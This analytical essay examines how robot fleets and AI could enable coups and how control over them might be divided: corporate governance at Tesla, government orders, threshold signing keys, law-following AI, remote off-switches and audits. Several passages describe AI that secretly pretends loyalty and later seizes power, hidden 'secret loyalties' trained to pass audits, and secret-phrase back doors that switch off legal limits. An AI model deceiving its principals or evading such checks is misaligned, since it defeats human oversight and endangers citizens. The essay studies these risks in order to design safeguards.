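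Police forces have automated much less than Ukraine's army. Their robots mostly inspect dangerous places and dispose of bombs under remote control. Boston Dynamics said in 2025 that more than 60 bomb squads and tactical teams in the United States and Canada used its robot dog, Spot. Police have rarely used robots as weapons. In Dallas in 2016, officers killed a gunman with explosives carried by a bomb-disposal robot. San Francisco's legislators voted in 2022 to let police use robots to kill in emergencies, then reversed it a week later after protests. Police robots keep officers out of danger but don't replace them, and a few dozen robot dogs could not control a crowd.

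### Whether mechanics could stop a coup

A ruler with a robot army would still depend on the people who repair it. *The real job of the Army's new 'robotics technicians' is constant adaptation* (Tucker, 2026) cites the US Special Forces' training chief, who says that battlefield autonomy demands more than drone pilots and mechanics. Robots can also wear out or be lost quickly in war. In *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"* (Mukhina, 2026), the commander says that machines that once lasted 12 to 15 missions now last three or four near the city of Kupiansk. At that rate, a thousand missions would use up about 250 to 330 robots, compared with about 70 to 80 before.

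Mechanics who maintain a robot army probably couldn't stop a two-day coup. The robots would have left the workshop before anyone knew about the plot, and most would keep working until it was over. But the new ruler would then have to hold the country for months, and a strike by mechanics could gradually disable the army. This safeguard will last until robots can repair each other and make their own spare parts.

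### Whether armies will give up their soldiers

Generals may resist full automation because they distrust new machines and because many of them owe their status to the soldiers they command. Forethought expects armies to be cautious but thinks competition will push them to automate anyway. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that military leaders will inevitably decide to replace human operators because AI will be faster and perhaps cheaper.

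So far, Ukraine's experience supports a more modest forecast. The army has adopted robots largely because it is short of people. Livingstone (2026), in *'We don't have infantry'*, reports that many front-line units had only 50% to 60% of their intended strength in February, and that in some sectors no more than 12 soldiers held 5 to 10 kilometres of the front. About 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave, and some 2 million men were avoiding mobilisation. These refusals to serve limited what the government could do, much as Hume would have expected, but also gave it a strong reason to buy machines.

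The commander of Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps suggested that ground robots might eventually replace up to a third of front-line soldiers, according to Asia Times. The Lowy Institute says that robots are not replacing infantry, because soldiers still have to clear trenches and buildings and hold ground. One difficulty, according to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), is that finding a way across a battlefield takes a lot of computing. This makes a robot expensive if the computer is on board and vulnerable to a broken link if it is somewhere else. But replacing a third of its front-line soldiers would still give an army many more robots than a coup might need.

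Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine also keeps people in charge of decisions to use force, partly because civilians live near the fighting. That reason is even stronger in a capital city, but it is unlikely to sway someone planning a coup.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader case for slow change. They argue that after a capable AI is invented, companies must still turn it into useful products and people must reorganise their work around them. American factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the way people worked in them. They expect adoption of AI to be especially slow where mistakes can kill. On this view, governments would have decades to notice the danger and write rules.

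Ground robots have spread much faster than that in Ukraine. The number of military units using them rose from 117 to 230 between January and May 2026, according to War on the Rocks. But this is a weak test of the argument, because Ukraine is fighting for survival and most of its robots do fairly simple jobs under remote control. Narayanan and Kapoor also left military AI out of their analysis. Their reasoning is more convincing for an army at peace, which has time for years of trials, than for one losing soldiers every day.

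### Whether rival armies would help

Other countries will have robots too. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 (Vivdych, 2026). Its General Staff counts only 3,213 since 2022, but either figure would mean Russia has used thousands. An enemy's robots make it harder for one country to conquer another, but they do little to protect citizens from their own president, who can use the foreign threat to justify buying more robots.

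Competition could also encourage armies to centralise command. The Jerusalem Post's *Factories can now build drones faster than armies can learn*, an opinion article, argues that forces will gain an advantage by turning thousands of machines into one commanded system. That system would be an attractive target for someone plotting a coup. But robots don't always concentrate authority. According to Bidochko, officers in Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps told a Ukrainian outlet that ground robots had let junior officers make more decisions. Rival forces within a country would protect against a coup better than rival countries would, provided that the forces took orders from different people and used different software.

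### Whether robots could refuse illegal orders

Developers could also build robots that refuse to take part in a coup. In principle, such robots might be more reliable than soldiers. A frightened officer may join a coup because it seems to be winning, whereas a robot could apply the same rule no matter how many others had joined. But a mistake in the rule would affect every robot that used it. If plotters worded an order so that it got past one robot, it would probably get past all of them.

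A robot would also have to recognise that an order was illegal. Suppose a president orders 2,000 robots to surround parliament and let nobody in, saying that terrorists are about to attack it. The order would be lawful if the threat were real, and the robots might have only the information that the president's staff gave them. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts might each accuse the other of breaking the law. Forethought warns that a committee that settled such questions for every robot could itself stage a coup.

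Soldiers sometimes need to disobey even when nobody is breaking the law. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a computer warning of American missiles was a false alarm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* questions whether military AI could allow this kind of disobedience. An army has good reasons to limit it, because an enemy could try to trick its robots into refusing legitimate orders.

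Rulers have their own reasons to worry about disobedient machines. *Algorithmic A-Legality* argues that "machine loyalty" is not loyalty, since a government can't put an AI on trial or frighten it with prison. Forethought warns that plotters might use AI that only pretends to serve them and later takes power for itself. These risks might deter a careful ruler, but one who wrongly trusted the robots could still carry out a coup.

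Even if robots were well designed to refuse certain orders, anyone who controlled both the signing key and the update system could send them new software that made them obey.

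## Who inside a company or state gives the orders

When a company controls a robot fleet, people have to give the orders, and those with the right to give an order often don't have the passwords to carry it out. Governments can also give the company orders, and these may come from a handful of officials.

### Legal authority and technical ability

Suppose that a company listed on the stock market made the 200 humanoids in the logistics firm's warehouse and also operates them. Several parties have some say over the robots:

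| Party | Legal authority | Technical ability |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Elect directors and vote on mergers | None |
| Board | Appoints and dismisses the chief executive | Usually none |
| Chief executive | Directs the staff | Often none in person |
| Engineers with access to the update system | Only what their managers allow | Can change every robot |
| The logistics firm | Sets the robots' tasks, within its contract | Can assign work and switch robots off |
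| Government | Can forbid or require some actions by law | Usually depends on the company's staff |

An engineer can use this access without permission. In May 2025 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, said that an unauthorised change to its chatbot Grok's instructions had made it bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said that whoever made the change had bypassed its review process. The change affected users everywhere until staff reversed it.

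A board can also have legal authority that it can't enforce. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. If a robot maker's directors dismissed a chief executive whose allies could still use the signing key, they would also need other staff to cancel those allies' access before anyone sent an update. Those staff would have to choose between obeying the board and obeying the chief executive.

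### Musk's "robot army"

Musk, who runs Tesla, has been unusually open about wanting a say over his company's robots. When a shareholder asked about Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, on an earnings call on 22 October 2025, Musk said he didn't feel comfortable building a "robot army" if shareholders could then oust him. He wanted "at least a strong influence" over it, but not control (Fore, 2025, *Elon Musk defends $1 trillion pay package*). He suggested a voting share in the mid-20s per cent, which would still let shareholders fire him if he went "insane".

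Electrek's *Elon Musk says he needs $1 trillion to control Tesla’s robot army* notes that Musk first said "control" and then switched to "strong influence", and suggests that "control" was what he really meant. That reads a lot into an unscripted answer. In early 2024, Musk had asked for about 25% of the votes, in a post that also said shareholders should be able to overrule him. Electrek also objects that citizens each get one vote in choosing who commands their army, whereas Musk wanted a quarter of the votes for himself.

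"Army" was probably a figure of speech, since Tesla promotes Optimus as a worker. Musk was also asking for job security, which is different from access to the robots. A chief executive could order the staff to update every Optimus without owning any shares, but a shareholder who had 25% of the votes and no job at Tesla couldn't command any of the robots.

### The pay plan and the vote

Tesla's board had already proposed a way to give Musk more votes. Its 2025 pay plan offers him 423.7 million shares in 12 equal parts. To earn each part, he must raise Tesla's market value to a new level, eventually $8.5 trillion, and meet one of 12 operating goals. The goals include delivering 20 million vehicles and putting 1 million robotaxis into service, according to Fore. Another is to deliver 1 million robots. Musk could therefore gain votes by producing the robots he wants to influence, although he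 could earn the other 11 parts without meeting the robot goal.

Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, two firms that advise investors how to vote, opposed the plan because of its size and the new shares that would dilute everyone else's. Several state treasurers and the investor group SOC also opposed it, saying they doubted the board would oversee Musk properly, according to Axios' *Tesla chair*. Musk called the two advisers "corporate terrorists" and argued that index funds follow their recommendations so closely that the advisers in effect control many public companies.

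The board's chair, Robyn Denholm, told shareholders that Musk might leave if they rejected the plan. She said it offered him the voting influence he valued most, but only if he stayed at least seven and a half years and Tesla grew enormously. To earn the plan's last two parts, he must also help arrange his own succession. *Elon Musk’s latest power grab*, an essay for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, questions whether Denholm was impartial, since she has made $534.6 million from Tesla shares as a director.

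More than 75% of the votes cast on 6 November 2025 were in favour, according to the pay consultancy Meridian (2025). Musk could vote his own shares, but about two-thirds of the other votes must also have been in favour. The result counts against his claim that the advisers control companies, because both had recommended voting against.

Denholm's defence also makes Musk sound harder to remove than his share of the votes would suggest. If Tesla would lose much of its value without him, dismissing him would cost shareholders a lot of money. His threat to build AI and robots at another company gives him influence beyond his shareholding.

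### How many votes Musk has

Press reports and commentaries have given Musk's stake in Tesla as 13%, 15% and about a fifth, and his possible future stake as 25%, 29% and 37%. Most of these figures are correct, but they measure different things. Tesla's *Form 10-K/A*, filed in April 2026, makes it possible to reconcile them.

At the end of 2025 Tesla had 3,752 million shares. These included 424 million under the new pay plan, which Musk hadn't earned, and 96 million from a temporary award, which he gave up in April 2026. Without those, 3,232 million remained, of which Musk's trust held 413 million:

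413 / 3,232 = 12.8%.

He also had options to buy 304 million more shares under a 2018 pay award. A Delaware court cancelled that award in 2024, and the state's supreme court restored it in December 2025. Including these,

(413 + 304) / (3,232 + 304) = 20.3%.

If he also earned every share in the 2025 plan, he would have

(717 + 424) / (3,536 + 424) = 28.8%.

The 15% figure probably counts Musk's 413 million shares and the temporary award. INET apparently gets its future figure of 37% by adding percentages without allowing for the new shares that would increase the total. The most useful figure for late 2026 is 20.3%, but Musk can vote the shares under option only after he buys them.

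Musk hadn't earned any of the 12 parts of Tesla's new share plan by May 2026, according to IANS's *Tesla shareholders to vote on Musk board seat* (2026). Tesla's company secretary votes the unearned shares in the same proportions as all other votes, so they can't change a result. If Tesla issued no other shares, Musk would pass 25% after earning seven parts.

Suppose that holders of 70% of Tesla's shares vote, including Musk, and a simple majority decides. His opponents then need 35 percentage points, all of which must come from other shareholders:

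| Musk's share | Other votes cast | Proportion of those votes needed to defeat him |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 57% | 61% |
| 20% | 50% | 70% |
| 25% | 45% | 78% |
| 29% | 41% | 85% |

If Musk held 25%, his opponents could still remove him, as he said they should be able to, but they would need almost four-fifths of the other votes.

### What shareholders can still stop

Shareholders can't dismiss a chief executive directly. They elect the board, and only three of Tesla's nine directors come up for election each year. On 3 December 2026 they re-elected Musk, Denholm and JB Straubel for three years, according to 金融界's *特斯拉股东批准2025年高管薪酬咨询性议案* (2026). Even if opponents won every seat at the next two annual meetings, they would not have a majority until 2028.

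Tesla considers every director independent except Musk and his brother Kimbal. But *Tesla (TSLA) proxy shows a board getting ready for a SpaceX merger* (Lambert, 2026) points out that the chair of Tesla's pay committee also sits on the board of SpaceX. Tesla's board has also gained a more reliable source of votes, because US regulators have cleared a programme that lets small shareholders sign up to have their shares automatically support the board, according to Lambert's *Tesla (TSLA) wins SEC OK to auto-vote retail shares with board* (2026).

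Musk has much firmer control of SpaceX, which cut off Russia's Starlink terminals. He owns about 45% of the company but has more than 80% of the votes. For several weeks in late 2026, a merger between SpaceX and Tesla seemed possible. *SpaceX-Tesla merger could provide 56% voting control for Elon Musk* (Mullick, 2026) reports an estimate that he might have held a majority of the votes in the combined company, so the other shareholders would have lost the power to overrule him.

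The talks collapsed on 7 December because the companies couldn't agree on terms, including what each was worth. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk’s dream to consolidate his business empire hit a wall*, notes that the merger would have needed the support of a majority of all Tesla's shares, so shares that weren't voted would have counted against it. Musk had called this "quite a high hurdle". His limited stake in Tesla did therefore restrain him, at least on a decision this large. Shareholders would have much less chance to object to a software update, because it needs no vote and they might never hear about it.

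There is no robot army yet. In September 2026 Tesla was making several hundred Optimus robots a week, but their hands broke and they coped badly with unfamiliar tasks (Lambert, *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, 2026). At 500 a week, Tesla would need about 38 years to make a million. In October it said it had started building Optimus on high-volume lines in California but gave no output target (EconoTimes, *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target*, 2026). Musk expects large-scale production around the end of 2027, and the planned capacity is a million a year (EconoTimes, *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*, 2026).

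### When a government makes a supplier withdraw a product

A government can overrule a company's shareholders, directors and chief executive. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced AI models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. An executive order in June had called for developers to voluntarily give the government access to new models before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice.

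A robot maker could face similar orders, since its machines and parts also cross borders. Export rules can also affect work inside the United States, because American law treats giving certain technology to a foreign employee as an export. A robot maker might therefore need a licence to let its foreign engineers work on its designs.

Robots already in use would be harder to withdraw than an AI model. When a developer removes a model from its servers, every customer who uses it there loses access. But a robot that carries its whole control model on board would keep working unless the government ordered the operator to disable it, and the owner might disconnect it first.

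### What suppliers know about how customers use their products

Suppliers may not know enough to prevent misuse. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know what role, if any, the company's model Claude had played in a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). The strike killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The US military's targeting system, Maven, reportedly used Claude at the time. Amodei said a human makes the final decision.

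A supplier would often learn from telemetry how a customer was using its robots. But an army would have good reason to block the telemetry, since it would reveal where the army's forces were. The better a customer protects itself from spying, the less the supplier can learn about how it uses the robots. The supplier's engineers might send a routine update to an army without knowing that its robots were about to surround a parliament.

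Suppliers also lose track of robots that change hands. In August 2022 a Russian firm exhibited a robot dog with a grenade launcher on its back at an arms fair near Moscow, and observers recognised an ordinary Unitree model under its black cloth. Two months later, Unitree, Boston Dynamics and four other companies promised not to arm their general-purpose robots and to review customers' plans for them where possible. Such reviews do little to stop someone who buys a robot from a reseller.

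### What Washington and Beijing can compel

Both governments can force a robot maker to do a great deal:

| Order | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over data | Possible with the right legal process, sometimes even for data held abroad | Intelligence and data laws require cooperation |
| Put state orders first | Presidents have used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress must periodically renew | A 2010 mobilisation law allows the state to requisition civilian goods |
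| Stop exports | Export controls | Export licences, now including some legged robots |
| Sign altered software | Unsettled | No clear legal limit |

The closest American precedent for an order to sign software came in February 2016, when a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The FBI needed Apple because iPhones accept only system software that carries Apple's signature. Apple publicly refused and challenged the order. The FBI then found another way to unlock the phone and dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether the government could compel a company to write and sign such software.

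In 1952, during the Korean War, U.S. President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. A robot maker could rely on that decision if a president tried to take over its plants without support from Congress. But someone planning a coup might need the robots for only two days, and a lawsuit could take longer than that.

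China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work and keep it secret. Lawyers for the telecoms company Huawei argued in 2018 that Chinese law did not let the government order companies to install back doors. The legal scholar Donald Clarke replied that the law's wording matters little if the government can ignore legal limits. Clarke's point seems decisive for a foreign customer, who cannot check whether a company received a secret order and has little reason to expect a Chinese court to block one.

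A less well-known Chinese rule, in force since September 2021, may matter more for robots. It requires companies to tell the industry ministry about security flaws in their network products within two days of learning of them. If Unitree followed the rule, the ministry knew about the 2025 Bluetooth flaw for months while customers' robots remained open to attack. Officials could then have exploited the flaw without ordering Unitree to build a back door, though that doesn't mean any did.

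American officials can also issue secret demands for data, so the two systems differ more in how easily a company can refuse than in what the government can ask for. Apple could fight the FBI in public and keep selling phones. In China, the billionaire Jack Ma criticised financial regulators in October 2020, and within days the authorities halted the record stock market listing of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled. In January 2023 Ant announced that his share of its votes would fall from more than 50% to about 6%.

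### When state power is a check

A government restrains a company most safely when it can stop the company's robots but can't use them itself. For example, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways without gaining the ability to drive them. If a government instead obtained a copy of the company's signing key, the robots would obey orders from either the government or the company.

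Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company's leaders would try to misuse its robots in the next decade, and a separate 10% chance that the officials who oversee them would. If every order needs the approval of both, misuse requires both to want it:

0.1 × 0.1 = 1%.

If either can command the robots alone, the chance that at least one of them tries is

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%.

The company alone would pose a 10% risk, so government involvement could make the danger ten times smaller or almost double it.

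The calculation assumes that the two groups act independently, but they may be allies. INET puts Musk's spending to help elect Donald Trump in 2024 at $288 million. Musk then led the administration's effort to cut the federal workforce before he and Trump fell out. While a company's chief and a president are close, each has less reason to block the other. A head of state who wanted the army's robots to obey him personally might then find the supplier willing to help.

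Officials who can refuse permission can also demand something in return for granting it. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in return for export licences. An official could similarly offer a robot maker a licence in exchange for footage from its customers' buildings. Such a bargain would be much harder to strike if the official had to publish the terms and a court could review them.

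By that standard, the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic is hard to judge. It stopped the company from supplying a product but did not give officials command of it, and it lasted less than three weeks. But The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing AI models. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether officials apply the same rules to every company or reward those that cooperate.

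## Ways to divide control over robots

Misuse is far less likely when a company and a government must both agree to it than when either can act alone. Most proposals for dividing control over robots extend that idea to more people and more control points, but each tends to protect one control point and leave another open. For example, requiring three generals to approve an order offers little protection if one engineer can send the robots software that omits the requirement.

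### Requiring three signatures out of five

A manufacturer could build robots that install an update only if at least three of five keyholders have signed it. The five might be the manufacturer, the owner, a regulator, a testing laboratory and a group that represents other users. Suppose that each would go along with an abuse with probability 0.1, and that they decide independently. The abuse passes if three, four or all five agree:

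10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086.

If three of five keyholders must approve an action, and each would independently approve an abusive one with probability 0.1, the abuse would get through with a probability of about 0.0086. This counts the 10 ways exactly three keyholders could approve it, the 5 ways four could, and the one way all five could. A single keyholder would let the abuse through with probability 0.1, so the three-of-five rule makes it about twelve times less likely.

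Keyholders may also be ill or out of contact. If each is unavailable with probability 0.05, a legitimate update fails when at least three are missing:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012.

A single keyholder would be missing 5% of the time, so the rule does better on both counts. Other thresholds trade one risk against the other:

| Signatures needed, out of five | Abuse passes | Legitimate update fails |
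|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.00003% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 0.86% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 0.046% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 23% |

Shared loyalties spoil the first of these figures. If a president appointed three of the keyholders and they always act together, the abuse passes whenever that group agrees, which has probability 0.1. The rule is then no safer than a single keyholder. Even two who always act together raise the figure to 2.8%:

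0.1 × (1 − 0.9³) + 0.9 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.028.

A leader who can dismiss keyholders has a similar advantage. If he can replace each one who refuses, and each replacement also has a 10% chance of agreeing, he gets approval for the abuse about 5% of the time. He will almost certainly get it if he can choose replacements he already trusts. Fixed terms and separate appointing bodies make it harder for him to dismiss and replace keyholders this way.

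Foreign keyholders would be harder to dismiss, but few armies would let a foreigner block their updates. Forethought cites the Quebec Agreement of 1943 as a model for sharing decisions between countries. Under it, the United States and Britain each promised not to use atomic bombs against anyone without the other's consent. Britain gave up that veto in 1948, when it badly needed American aid.

Some organisations already divide control over signing keys. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, needs at least three of seven trusted volunteers to unlock the equipment that holds its master key. Uptane, an open design for car updates, requires signatures from two separately protected sets of keys. But one carmaker can hold both sets, so the design protects better against theft than against misuse by the carmaker's chief executive. No major robot maker appears to need an outsider's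 signature to release a software update.

Keyholders must also understand what they are signing. They can rebuild an ordinary program from its source code and check that the result matches the update, though this takes skilled staff and delays urgent fixes. But a control model consists of millions or billions of numbers that nobody can check just by reading them. Forethought suggests recording a model's digital fingerprint right after training and keeping copies in several places, so that people can detect later changes to the model. This wouldn't reveal a secret loyalty that was already present when the fingerprint was recorded. Signatures also provide no protection when the model runs on the operator's servers.

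### Splitting the command of an army

Forethought describes two ways to keep one person from commanding enough military robots for a coup. An army could put junior officers in charge of small groups of robots, so that a general could command a large force only through human subordinates. Or the robots could form a single force that acts only when several officials approve an order. Bigger changes to the robots' goals might need more approvals, and a court could veto unlawful orders.

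Command of military robots could be split among many junior officers or require approval from a committee of officials, but either arrangement would slow the army down. Robots under fire can't wait for a committee, so officials would have to approve a mission and an area in advance and leave later decisions to officers or machines. Splitting command among junior officers also lets a plotter choose his accomplices. If 100 officers each command 100 robots, a president who wants 2,000 robots around parliament needs only the 20 most loyal officers. A committee gives him less choice of accomplices, but it has few enough members that he could bribe or threaten them.

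A two-person rule also has to apply to the person at the top. Two American officers must turn their keys together to launch a land-based nuclear missile, but the president alone can order them to do it. The requirement guards against a rogue officer but does little to stop a president from misusing the missiles.

Forethought tentatively suggests a stricter limit, under which fully autonomous weapons could never fire on a country's own citizens. Human soldiers would have to deal with any human uprising. A president might try to get around this limit by claiming that foreign agents were behind a protest. Forethought would also restrict general-purpose robots that someone could quickly turn into a fighting force, which could bring some warehouse robots under military-style rules.

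### Buying from several suppliers

An army that buys robots from several suppliers is less vulnerable to any one manufacturer or control model. Forethought wants enough independent makers that none could carry out a coup by subverting only its own robots. The makers would also need to use AI from different developers, because a developer whose AI had designed every robot might be able to subvert them all.

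Dividing control over robots effectively takes more than a handful of contracts. If five suppliers each make a fifth of the robots, each supplier's share of the force is larger than that of the few battalions that carried out some past coups. Protection therefore depends on whether the other robots are close enough to respond and whether anyone orders them to. Davidson was more hopeful on the podcast AXRP. He expects armies to run hundreds of different AI systems on many kinds of equipment, and thinks it might be very hard for a company to make sure they would all ultimately obey it.

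Using several software suppliers costs more than using one. In the earlier example, software for a fleet costs $50 million a year plus $500 for each robot. An army with 100,000 robots would pay $1,000 per robot each year with one supplier, but $3,000 with five suppliers that each developed their own software. The army would also need five sets of spare parts. A leader who wanted a single supplier could argue, perhaps correctly, that it would save money.

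### Robots that put the law above their commander

AI that refuses illegal orders would limit what a commander can do with robots. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) sets out a research programme for building such systems. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that this proposal extends an old principle of agency law, that people who act for someone else must still obey the law.

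*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) contrasts such systems with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their principals and have no built-in legal limits. It discusses a hypothetical from a US Supreme Court dissent, in which a president orders a commando unit to assassinate a political rival. Human soldiers would have a duty to refuse and might fear prison if they obeyed. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that punishment would work on AI. Developers may not want to design AI that can lose them money by being punished, people may be unable to disable a very capable system, and the threat of being disabled might not deter it anyway.

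O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress fund government AI agents only if they pass a test of whether they obey the law. They feel strongly about this for surveillance, policing, prosecution and prisons. For private users, they think police and lawsuits may be enough protection. That seems reasonable for ordinary crimes, but a company that had used its robots to seize power would have little to fear from either.

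AI systems have quickly become better at understanding legal texts. According to *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), one OpenAI model earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while another earned several A+ grades in 2025. Deciding how such systems should apply the law is harder. Workshop participants considered whether they should follow a law's wording or its purpose, and how strictly they should do so, since people resent perfect enforcement even of traffic laws they support.

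*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that laws written for people may not cover acts that become harmful only at AI's speed or scale. For example, one person with a camera in a public square is usually harmless, but 50,000 robots with cameras could follow everyone in a city.

A leader has several ways around such limits. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan mention a back door that would let a user switch the limits off with a secret phrase. They also expect an argument over whether Congress can impose these limits, given the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. Anyone who controlled the robots' updates could also remove the limits.

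### Who can press the emergency stop

Forethought wants autonomous weapons to have a remote off-switch under human control. The switch would be largely hard-coded, so that it would still work if the AI had learned the wrong behavior in training.

The off-switch would also give its holder power over everyone who relied on the machines. Someone who could halt every delivery robot in a country might win concessions by threatening to do it. Plotters with a few human battalions could use the army's off-switch to disable the robots defending the government.

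Stopping armed robots should need fewer approvals than arming them. If three of five keyholders have approved an attack on parliament, only two remain who might object, so stopping the robots should need two approvals at most. In general, if arming takes *k* approvals out of *n*, stopping should take no more than *n* − *k*.

Letting two of the five keyholders stop the robots, rather than requiring three, makes wrongful stops more likely. If each keyholder independently had a 10% chance of joining a wrongful stop, at least two would join 8.1% of the time, and at least three would join 0.86% of the time. An army could accept that risk in peacetime, because its robots would only stand idle in their barracks for a while. A sudden stop in a hospital or power station could kill people, so stops there should require more approvals or leave essential functions running.

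Designers can limit the reach and duration of the stop order. It might cover one region at a time, or expire after an hour unless a third keyholder agreed to extend it. They also have to decide what a robot does when it loses its signal. If it carries on, a rebel commander can jam the stop order to keep his robots running, but if it halts, anyone with a jammer can stop it. Armies will probably prefer robots that carry on, because enemy jamming is far more common than rebellion by generals.

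European law will soon require a remote stop for many civilian machines. Under the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, a supervisor must be able to receive information remotely from autonomous mobile machinery, according to the equipment maker HMS Networks. Computer & Automation's *Forced to act* adds that the supervisor must be able to stop and restart the machine or move it to a safe position. These rules protect people near the machine, but if the operator provides the stop through its own servers, it will also be able to halt the machines in every warehouse.

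### Robots that work without their maker

A robot can lose abilities even if nobody wants to harm its owner. In late 2024 the American start-up Embodied ran out of money. Its $800 companion robot for children, Moxie, relied on remote servers to hold a conversation. Embodied released an update that let owners connect Moxie to free software on their own computers, but this was possible only because the company still had staff to write and sign the update.

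A warehouse could reduce its dependence on the company operating its robots by insisting in advance on fleet-management software that runs on site and login credentials that its own server can renew. A third party could hold the necessary code and keys and release them if the operator failed or withdrew its service. The warehouse would then need staff to run the system and might miss security fixes. The operator could also restore the warehouse's dependence through a later update, unless the warehouse had the right to refuse it.

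Repair rights reduce the manufacturer's power to withhold parts and maintenance. A mechanic needs spare gearboxes, fault codes and the tool that makes a robot accept a new part. Open interfaces, which let other companies' software connect to a robot, would allow the warehouse to change its fleet-management software without buying 200 new humanoids. Manufacturers often object that such access also helps attackers, and sometimes it does. A repair tool that can change a motor's force limit could be dangerous if an attacker got it. But manufacturers also make money by keeping repairs to themselves.

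The law is slowly shifting towards giving owners more control over their machines. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has entitled users of connected products to the data those products generate, which they can share with an independent repairer. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission sued the tractor maker Deere in January 2025, alleging that it unfairly restricted farmers' repairs. But in December 2025 Congress dropped a proposal to give the armed forces broader rights to repair their own equipment.

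All these measures protect owners from suppliers, which can be a drawback when the owner is dangerous. SpaceX could cut off Russian forces because their terminals depended on its network. No supplier could stop a ruler whose robots worked offline and whose own mechanics could repair them.

### What outside auditors can check

Audits mainly address secret loyalties and other hidden changes to software. Forethought recommends dividing AI development among teams, so that no one group can both train a model and certify it. Davidson said on AXRP that the teams must also keep their tests secret from each other, because people inserting a loyalty could train the model to pass if they could read the auditors' code. This secrecy slows research, since engineers often work faster when they can see each other's code.

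Forethought also proposes training AI to alert independent parties if someone asks for its help with a coup. A robot trained this way might report an illegal order that its human supervisors had kept quiet about. But false alarms would be embarrassing, and an army would worry that the alerts could leak its plans.

A leader can weaken an audit without cancelling it, by choosing a friendly auditor or classifying the results. Ordinary product certification has some of the same weaknesses. Under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer whose product needs an outside examination chooses the examining body, which can publish its report only with the manufacturer's consent. National authorities can still ask for the results.

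### Competition law and import bans

Competition authorities can stop one company from buying its rivals or from using its control of one product to shut competitors out of the market for another. For robots, they should look at signing keys and interfaces as well as sales, because competition among manufacturers does little to divide control if all their robots depend on one keyholder. Such cases take years, and a government can appoint regulators who don't bring them.

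Blocking one merger can also lead to another that concentrates control. Amazon abandoned its purchase of iRobot, the maker of Roomba vacuums, in January 2024 after the European Commission objected. In December 2025 iRobot filed for bankruptcy and agreed to a takeover by its main manufacturer, the Chinese company Picea. Picea already made the robots, and the takeover gave it the brand and software as well. iRobot had other serious problems, so the failed merger was probably only part of the cause of its bankruptcy.

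Import bans are often a poor way to spread control. Suppose four Chinese firms each sell 20% of the robots in the United States and two American firms sell 10% each. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration is 4 × 20² + 2 × 10² = 1,800. If a ban removed the Chinese firms and the American ones split the market equally, the index would rise to 2 × 50² = 5,000. The share of new robots coming from companies that the US government can give orders to would also rise, from 20% to 100%.

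Buyers would still be safer from sabotage by Beijing, but citizens who fear an American president would have more to worry about, particularly since the Department of War decides which foreign robots are exempt from the ban. Approving suppliers in several allied countries, as Alden proposes for a transitional period, would reduce dependence on China without leaving the market to two or three domestic firms. Making those approvals permanent would be even better for the United States.

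### Law and practice in late 2026

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with software that can connect to a device or network. Security updates must install automatically by default where appropriate, but owners must be able to postpone them or opt out. Where feasible, manufacturers must separate security fixes from new features, so that a warehouse can close a security hole without accepting a new camera function. Products must also protect their commands and programs from changes "not authorised by the user". Fines for the most serious breaches can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher.

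These rules still leave the manufacturer in a strong position. It must keep essential functions available after an incident, but the act does not generally require robots to work without the maker's servers or accept another company's software. Robots sold before 11 December 2027 are exempt from most of the rules unless someone substantially modifies them. The European Union (2024) also exempted products made exclusively for defence or national security, so the rules do not cover the robots most useful in a coup.

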